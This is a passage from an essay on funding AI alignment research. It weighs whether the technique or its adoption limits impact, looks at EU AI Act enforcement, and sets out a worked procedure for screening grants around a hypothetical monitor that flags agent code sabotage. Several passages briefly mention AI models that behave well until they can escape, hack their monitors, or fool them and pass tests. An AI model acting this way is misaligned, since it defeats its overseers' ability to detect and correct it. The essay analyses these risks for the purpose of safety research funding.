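| The measure works if a developer uses it properly | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A developer adopts it and uses it properly | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Headroom of the technique | 1.25 | 10 |
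| Headroom of adoption and use | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Adoption is higher in the second column on the assumption that developers will take precautions more seriously when the danger is obvious. Even if adoption stayed at 0.3, the technique would still be the weaker link for the stronger models.

Whether adoption is the limiting link also varies by risk. Developers already have safeguards against misuse, so what matters most may be whether they pay for them and apply them to all traffic. For loss of control, developers' frameworks mostly describe research that is still under way or planned.

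Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as ignoring instructions. Competition seems much less likely to make companies fund a safeguard against a model that behaves perfectly until it has a chance to escape, because customers would see no difference until it was too late.

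One situation can quickly turn into the other. A commenter on Redwood Research's article hoped for a set of cheap control techniques that companies could pick up and use, but worried that models' growing ability to hack would wipe out many of the gains, because monitors are software that a model can attack. A technique could therefore stop working before anyone has used it.

The head of CeSIA has a good reply to people who doubt that existing practices are enough. Using those practices would show where they fail, through incident reports and thorough tests. This is a reason for adoption even if techniques are the deeper problem, because researchers learn more about a monitor when a developer runs it on real agents. The reply is weaker against the danger that most worries Mills's source, a model that can reliably fool its monitors. Such a model would produce reassuring test results, and the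 developer would learn only that it had passed.

### How a law changes the adoption link

Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In Shlegeris's early model, these powers add pressure that doesn't depend on whether the company's leaders care about safety.

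The fine alone may put less pressure on developers than it seems to. If a large developer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of receiving the maximum fine for skipping a measure, the expected cost is 0.3% of turnover. A company that cared only about fines would skip any measure that cost more than that. Losing access to the EU market would hurt much more, but a regulator may be reluctant to impose such a severe penalty. Enforcement can also make a company less willing to cooperate, which gives the Commission a reason to use its powers carefully.

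Unlike persuasion inside one company, a law can apply to every developer that sells in the same market. A careful developer then loses less by being careful, which weakens the concern that new safety techniques slow down only the companies that adopt them. A law helps less if a developer can train and use its models somewhere else.

But Redwood Research explains why legal pressure may lead companies to adopt the wrong measures. Lawmakers have to choose measures in advance, favor those an inspector can verify, and fend off companies' attempts to weaken the rules. By the time a rule takes effect, the technique it requires may be out of date. A company that adopts a detector only because it has to may also run it badly.

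Lawmakers could avoid choosing techniques by setting a limit on risk and letting developers decide how to meet it. If nobody knew how to make a model safe enough, its developer would have to wait, and would have a strong reason to fund the missing research. Shlegeris agrees that such a limit would lead to efficient choices but doubts it will happen. He expects companies to run something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover per year, which no regulator would knowingly allow. So if a company officially assesses its risk as below a legal limit, he thinks the assessment is probably wrong.

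## How to look for the limiting link before funding

Because the limiting link depends on the technique, the risk and the generation of models, a funder has to look for it one project at a time. A grantmaker could do this in five steps:

1. Write each link as an event, with a named actor and a sign that people could observe.
2. Estimate the chance of each event, given that the earlier ones have happened, as a range.
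3. Rank the links by how much a dollar spent on each would raise the project's expected impact.
4. Before paying for anything expensive, run the cheap checks that the project is likely to fail.
5. Fund the research, fund another link, pay in stages, or decline.

The evidence for these steps comes mostly from factories, development economics and the US city trials, so how well they work for alignment grants is partly a matter of judgement.

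### What alignment funders have asked applicants

In 2025 and 2026, alignment funders mostly asked what applicants would find out and why it would matter, though AISI also asked how people would apply the findings. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, set eligibility criteria for each area of technical research and described threat models (ways AI could cause a catastrophe) that a project might address. Its applicants started with a 300-word expression of interest, according to the grant directory Granted AI, and those with promising ideas then wrote a full proposal.

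Coefficient Giving also looks for projects itself. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from the research training program MATS, describes write-ups that assess a possible grant's importance, neglectedness (how few people are working on it) and tractability (how easily more work would make progress). Staff interview outside experts for these write-ups.

An applicant could answer most of these questions well without naming anyone who would use the result. "Developers need better monitoring" is probably true, but it gives a funder nothing to check. Even a 300-word form has room for one more sentence saying which team at which organization would have to change what it does, and how.

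### Writing each link as an event

Suppose a funder is considering whether to fund a monitor that reads the code AI agents write and flags possible sabotage. The chances below are invented for illustration.

| Link | Event that would show it held | Best guess | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The finding holds | A second team gets a similar detection rate on sabotage it wrote itself | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 |
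| It carries over to frontier models | A developer's evaluation team gets a similar rate on its newest model | 0.6 | 0.4–0.8 |
| A developer tries it | The team that watches internal agents runs it on a month of stored sessions | 0.4 | 0.2–0.6 |
| The developer keeps it in production | It is still running after two more model releases | 0.3 | 0.1–0.5 |
| The developer uses it with fidelity | It covers nine-tenths of agent sessions, and someone reviews each alarm within a day | 0.7 | 0.5–0.9 |
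| Its use prevents harm | In staged attacks, it stops sabotage that would otherwise get through | 0.5 | 0.3–0.7 |

The city trials show why it helps to write the events down in advance. The Behavioural Insights Team kept thorough records of its trials, but not of whether each city went on to use the nudge. DellaVigna and colleagues needed an average of four exchanges with each department to find out. When a city had used only parts of a nudge, the researchers counted the nudge as adopted if at least half of its components appeared in later messages. They could apply that rule because the trial plans had listed the components. A funder could put similar definitions in the grant agreement.

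Naming a role as well as a person is safer. In 27 of the 73 cases, all the city staff who had worked on the trial had left the department by the time DellaVigna and colleagues got in touch.

This step is biased toward links that are easy to observe. It is much easier to see whether a monitor is still running than whether it prevents harm, so a funder who tracks only visible events may reward projects that get installed but do nothing.

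### Estimating the chances, and how experts get them wrong

The six best guesses multiply to 0.0126, so the project's expected impact is about 1.3% of what it would be if every link held. With every link at the bottom of its range, the product is 0.0005, and with every link at the top, it is 0.091, nearly 200 times as much. Neither extreme is likely, since all six guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. But the ranges are wide enough that a product of 0.015 instead of 0.012 is a poor reason to fund one project over another.

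Experts may be better at guessing an overall rate than at explaining it. In *Predicting adoption of nudges in U.S. cities*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) asked people to forecast the city study's results before publishing them. The 118 respondents were mostly researchers, with some staff from nudge units and government. On average, they predicted that cities would adopt 32% of the nudges, close to the actual 27%.

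The forecasters did much worse at predicting which nudges cities would adopt. They expected adoption to be 11 percentage points higher when the city already sent the message, but the true gap was 55 points. The 14 government workers did better than the others but still predicted a gap of only 22 points. Forecasters also expected the size of a nudge's effect to matter more than it did. Across all the features in the survey, the predicted effects were negatively correlated with the real ones, and researchers and practitioners made nearly the same mistakes.

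A funder who made this error would misjudge individual projects badly. With the correct average of 27% and a gap of 11 points, the funder would expect cities to adopt about 24% of new messages and 35% of changes to existing ones, but cities actually adopted 12% and 67%.

About a third of the forecasters mentioned something like inertia when asked why cities don't adopt nudges, yet they predicted the same gap as everyone else. They knew about the barrier but not where it applied, so asking experts to list what could go wrong is unlikely to be enough.

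A fact about the organization may be more useful. DellaVigna and colleagues could predict adoption with an AUROC of 0.78 using only whether the city already sent the message, compared with 0.72 using all the other features in their main analysis. A funder could ask a developer whether it already runs a monitor that the new technique would improve, and who maintains it. But this is the best predictor for letters sent by US cities, and the best one for AI companies may be different. The forecasters' mistake is a reason not to be too confident about what it is.

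### Ranking links by gain per dollar

Suppose $100,000 would pay for an engineer to fit the sabotage monitor to one developer's systems and maintain it through two model releases. The funder thinks this would raise the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 that the developer keeps the monitor in production. The same money could pay for more test cases and a better-designed monitor, raising the chance that the finding holds from 0.5 to 0.6. A third option is to spend $20,000 on packaging the code so that a developer can easily try it.

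| Spending | Change in the link | Project's expected impact | Gain | Gain per $10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | – | 0.0126 | – | – |
| $100,000 on keeping it in production | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.0210 | 67% | 6.7% |
| $100,000 on the finding | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.0151 | 20% | 2.0% |
| $20,000 on making it easy to try | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.0158 | 25% | 12.5% |

The engineer adds more than three times as much as better research for the same money. But the packaging adds the most per dollar, even though a trial isn't the least likely link. A funder with $120,000 could pay for both the packaging and the engineer and raise the project's expected impact to 0.0263, slightly more than double.

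Because the links multiply, the proportional gain from improving one depends only on its chance before and after the spending, so the funder can rank these options without knowing the total. If the engineer adds 20 points to the production link, expected impact grows by at least 40%, wherever that link starts in its range. Adding 10 points to the finding raises expected impact by at most 25%.

The ranking depends much more on what the money can buy. If the developer won't give an outside engineer access to its systems, $100,000 might raise the production link only to 0.35, a gain of 17%, which is less than the research would achieve. The engineer has to bring the link to at least 0.36 to be the better choice. Funders should probably spend more time on this estimate than on refining the starting chances. They could, for example, ask the developer exactly what an engineer would be allowed to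 change.

Economists who advise poor countries have a similar reason for not just attacking the worst problem. *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics* (Rodrik, 2013) gives the example of a poor country with a huge tax on its aircraft industry. The tax might be the largest distortion in the economy, but removing it would do little because the country has hardly any aircraft industry. Rodrik recommends looking for the reform with the largest direct effect, then checking for side effects elsewhere.

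### Queues, prices and camels

Two methods from other fields describe signs of a limiting link that funders can look for directly, which helps because they often won't have good numbers for every link.

Eliyahu Goldratt introduced the first, the theory of constraints, in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. In a factory, one step usually limits output, and running the others faster only piles up half-finished goods in front of it. Goldratt's method is to find that step, get as much as possible from its existing capacity, match the other steps to its pace, and only then spend money on expanding it. Once that step is no longer the constraint, another one is, so managers start again.

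A funder of alignment research can look for what is held up and what it is waiting for. If a developer's safety team has a long list of outside techniques it wants to try but no time to try them, the constraint is the team's time. Research is the constraint if the team has been looking for a decent sabotage monitor and can't find one.

Goldratt's second step is easy to overlook. Suppose the team has 50 days a year to test outside techniques and each test takes five days, so it can test ten. If researchers delivered code that already worked with the developer's records, and that cut each test to two days, the team could test 25 without hiring anyone.

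*The performance of the theory of constraints methodology* (Mabin and Balderstone, 2003) analyzed more than 80 successful applications of the method, mainly in manufacturing, and found significant improvements in operations and finances. Extensive searches found no reports of failure, but it is more likely that companies don't write about their failures than that the method never fails. Watson (2007) gives somewhat better evidence, citing academic tests in which manufacturing systems using the method outperformed those using several rival approaches.

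Unwanted work is also easier to miss in a research field than in a factory. Half-finished goods take up floor space, but a paper that no developer wants just goes unread. A long queue is therefore good evidence of a constraint, but a missing queue could mean either that there is nothing worth trying or that nobody is looking.

The second method is growth diagnostics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco proposed it in *Growth Diagnostics* (2005) because economists were giving poor countries long lists of reforms without saying which to do first. Its goal is to find the most binding constraint, the problem whose removal would increase growth the most. Santos and Hani stress in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* that identifying this constraint requires comparing problems rather than studying one alone.

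The analyst works down a tree of possible causes. If a country has little private investment, for example, either finance is too expensive or investments don't pay enough. Interest rates help to tell these apart, because they tend to be high when savings are scarce and low when good projects are scarce. Rodrik thought the problem was expensive finance in Brazil and low returns in El Salvador. Making Brazil a better place to do business would mostly have increased competition for scarce savings and pushed interest rates up further.

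A binding constraint is generally scarce and therefore expensive, as Harvard's Growth Lab puts it, and the next question is why nobody has removed it. Alignment research has few market prices, but a funder can look at what people give up to get what they need. If a developer offers outside researchers staff time and model access to get better monitors, good monitors are probably scarce. If researchers with a good monitor spend six months trying to get a meeting, the developer's attention is scarcer than good monitors.

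The kinds of activity that do well can also point to the limiting link. Hahn, in *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth*, quotes Hausmann's example of the Sahara, where camels are common and hippopotamuses are not. Camels need much less water, which suggests that water limits animal life there. Similarly, the probes that reached production at Google add almost nothing to the cost of running a model. If expensive monitors that work equally well rarely reach production, cost may be the binding constraint. But the probes also performed well, which could also explain their adoption, and developers don't publish lists of the monitors they didn't deploy.

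Rodrik also concluded from the camels that asking successful firms about their problems can be misleading, because those firms have learned to cope. Hahn replied that a camel would still worry about water, and suggested that the constraints on existing firms might differ from those that stop new firms from starting. Both points are useful for interviews with developers. A team that has put three safety techniques into production can describe how to do it, but a funder should also ask about the techniques the team dropped, and talk to researchers whose work never got a trial.

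Funders may be especially tempted to blame adoption because it is hard to rule out. Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues report a similar problem in *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, where more than a decade of practice showed that finance was often hard to disprove as the constraint. Nearly every safety technique could have more users, just as nearly every firm could use more money. A funder should therefore decide in advance what would count against adoption as the limiting link. For example, a willing developer could give the technique a fair trial and find that it does no better than what the company already has, as happened with sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind.

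Rodrik concedes that the method is hard and that analysts can never be sure they have found the right constraint, but he thinks it is useful because it makes people defend their assumptions. If someone recommends a reform, others can ask which constraint it is supposed to relax and what the evidence is. An adviser who recommends paying for adoption work should be able to answer the same questions. The answers will go out of date, so a funder needs to ask again when a new generation of models arrives.

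### Testing the cheap, likely failures first

*R&D project scheduling when activities may fail* (2008) points out that research on project planning had typically ignored the chance of failure. When any failed link can end a project, the order in which a funder checks the links can greatly affect the cost.

*Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on the cheapest way to find out whether a system works when each test costs money. The best order is known for a simple chain, where the system needs every part and the parts fail independently. The tester divides the cost of each test by the chance that the part fails it, starts with the lowest result and stops at the first failure.

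Comparing two tests shows why. Suppose tests 1 and 2 cost c₁ and c₂ and fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Starting with test 1 costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average, because the second test is necessary only if the first one passes. Starting with test 2 costs c₂ + (1 − q₂)c₁. The first order is cheaper when q₂c₁ is less than q₁c₂, which is the same as

c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂

In a longer chain, swapping any two neighboring tests that break this rule lowers the expected cost, so the best order has no such pair.

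Suppose the funder can spend $5,000 asking likely adopters whether they would use the sabotage monitor if it worked, and there is a 60% chance they say no. The experiment to test whether it works costs $300,000 and has a 50% chance of failing.

| First check | Cost divided by chance of failure | Expected cost of this order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask the adopters | $8,333 | $5,000 + 0.4 × $300,000 = $125,000 |
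| Run the experiment | $600,000 | $300,000 + 0.5 × $5,000 = $302,500 |

Either way, 20% of such projects pass both checks. Asking first saves an average of $177,500 per project, because the funder usually doesn't have to pay for the experiment.

The calculation assumes that the adopters' answers are reliable, that the funder stops after a no, and that the experiment has no value if nobody adopts the monitor. The general rule also assumes that the checks fail independently and that the funder knows the probabilities.

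The order here doesn't depend much on the exact probabilities. Asking first is cheaper unless the chance of a no is below 1%. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (Tan and Nagarajan, 2026) studies testers who know only a range for each probability and want to limit the expected cost in the worst case. For a simple chain, the worst case is that every test is as likely as possible to pass, because the tester then runs more tests on average. A cautious funder can therefore apply the same rule using the lowest plausible chance of failure for each check.

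Assuming that links are independent is more of a problem for long chains. Developers might prefer monitors that are more likely to work, for example, because their engineers can tell a promising design from a poor one. This kind of dependence can affect the cost of an order when there are more than two checks, but with only two, the cost depends only on how often the first check fails. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the cheapest order becomes NP-complete when results depend on one another, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A project with six links has only 720 possible orders, which a computer could compare, but estimating how the links depend on one another is harder.

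If time is short, a funder may want to run several checks at once instead of waiting for each answer. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) studies testers who have a deadline and can run tests simultaneously. Running checks this way can be worth the extra money when a developer is about to settle the design of its next monitoring system. But it is rarely worth skipping a three-week inquiry before a year-long experiment.

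Asking also takes developers' time. An hour's conversation about each application to AISI's first round would have taken more than 800 hours from teams already short of time, compared with about 100 hours for the shortlist alone. A funder could also discuss several related proposals in one meeting. Fixed application rounds, which the Long-Term Future Fund tried again in early 2025, make that easier because the proposals arrive together.

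### When the adopters' answers are wrong

The weakest assumption is that adopters know what they will do. In the city trials, the Behavioural Insights Team tried to test only nudges that the city could plausibly adopt. This was somewhat like getting the city's agreement in advance, yet cities adopted only 27% of the nudges tested.

A developer's no can also be wrong. It may turn down a monitor because it can't imagine one that works, then want it badly after seeing the results or having an accident. Suppose 40% of developers would adopt the monitor, but a quarter of them say no when asked, and 30% of the rest say yes. The chance of a yes is then 48%.

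| | Expected cost | Chance that the monitor works and a developer adopts it | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run the experiment without asking | $300,000 | 0.20 | $1.5 million |
| Ask first, with reliable answers | $125,000 | 0.20 | $625,000 |
| Ask first, with unreliable answers | $149,000 | 0.15 | $993,000 |

Even these rather poor answers cut the cost of each success by a third. A funder with a limited budget and many similar projects to choose from should still ask before funding one.

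A funder with plenty of money and few good projects faces a different tradeoff. Following the unreliable answers saves the funder $151,000 but lowers the chance of success by five percentage points, which is a bad trade if a success is worth more than about $3 million. Some alignment funders may be in this position if talent is scarcer than money, as attendees at the Summit on Existential Security thought. They should still ask, since a no could help them find the link that needs work, but they shouldn't treat it as final.

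A funder can get better answers by asking for something that takes the developer a little effort. Anyone can say that a monitor sounds useful, but a team that names an engineer, sets aside a week for a trial and says what detection rate it would need has probably thought about using it. The funder could also show the team a made-up results table and ask what they would do if the real results looked like that.

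### Fund the research, fund the link, stage the grant or decline

Once the cheap checks are done, the funder has to choose what to pay for.

| What the funder has learned | Sensible choice |
| --- | --- |
| A developer has set aside time for a trial, but nobody knows whether the monitor works | Fund the research |
| The monitor works, but the developer has nobody to install or maintain it | Fund that link, for example by paying for an engineer |
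| Several links are uncertain, and a small pilot could settle one of them | Pay in stages |
| One link is very unlikely to hold, money can't improve it, and there is no other route to impact | Decline |

To fund a link other than research, funders may have to change what they do. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that governments invest more in supporting adoption after a trial, as they have invested in running trials over the past decade. They also suggest that, before choosing to test something, governments check whether an agency has the systems and lasting support to use it.

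Funders can limit the loss from a project that fails early by paying in stages, as Development Innovation Ventures does with its tiered grants. Suppose the funder splits the $300,000 experiment into a $60,000 pilot and a $240,000 main study, and the pilot catches 60% of the monitors that don't work. Since half don't work, 30% of projects stop after the pilot. The expected cost falls from $300,000 to $228,000, or from $125,000 to $96,200 if the funder reliably asks adopters first.

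The Global Innovation Fund, which supports projects in poor countries, funds small pilots, then larger demonstrations, then expansion, and decides after each stage whether to continue. *How RCTs inform scaling decisions* (Chomitz, 2024) reviews the fund's first five projects built around randomized trials. In Pakistan, a trial showed which small payments to parents increased child immunization most, and the results helped persuade the government and a major donor to expand the program. Two other projects stopped after trials showed that their ideas didn't work as hoped.

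The remaining two cases show how a staged process can miss the limiting link. A project in India planned to fight anemia by adding nutrients to rice that the government already gave away. It had checked two plausible links by getting early government support and testing whether people would accept the rice. But it couldn't solve problems with a third link, manufacturing and distribution, so the trial never took place.

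Early results did not support a program in Botswana to help young women avoid HIV and unintended pregnancy, and the fund declined to pay for more. The program expanded anyway, and Chomitz says the organization used lessons from the trial to refine it. Perhaps the fund stopped too early, or the program spread without working very well.

Chomitz also noticed that only the two projects that went on to expand had produced communications plans, and that both had strong partnerships with the government that would run the program. With five cases this is weak evidence, and a project that is going well has more reason to write such a plan. Testing whether people would use something as intended didn't fit the fund's stages well, because it could be too expensive for a pilot and fall outside the criteria for a demonstration. An alignment funder who pays in stages should make sure that one stage covers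 this testing.

### Does screening for adoption starve early research?

A serious objection to this procedure is that it would lead funders to reject research that nobody wants yet. A funder who tried to ask likely adopters in 2016 whether they would use linear probes would have been told no or found nobody to ask, yet Google was using the probes on Gemini ten years later.

Screening could also give developers a veto over research they find inconvenient. A company has a reason to say it wouldn't use a test that might delay its next release. If every funder listened, the field would end up with techniques that are cheap and easy for developers to accept. Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that these techniques may share the same weaknesses.

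The best reply is that a funder should ask about adoption only when a project's case depends on it. For early research, the first link is usually other researchers building on it, so the funder should ask them whether they would. If developers would rather avoid a test, the likely adopter may be a regulator. A negative answer doesn't have to end a project. If developers say the sabotage monitor would be too slow, the funder could pay for a faster one.

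This reply is only partly convincing, because applicants respond to what they think funders want. Even if a funder makes exceptions for early work, researchers who see a question about adoption on the application form may choose safer topics and never apply. A funder could set aside a fixed share of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for projects that don't have to answer it. There is no good evidence on how large that share should be.

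A funder could also find out how many good projects its screening rejects. DellaVigna and colleagues recommend keeping systematic records of what gets adopted and what gets in the way, since experts can't learn which barriers matter most without them. Records of funded projects alone won't reveal good projects that the funder turned away. To find those, the funder could fund a few randomly chosen projects that failed the adoption check. If it funded ten and developers later adopted four, it would know that it had been rejecting too many projects because of the check.
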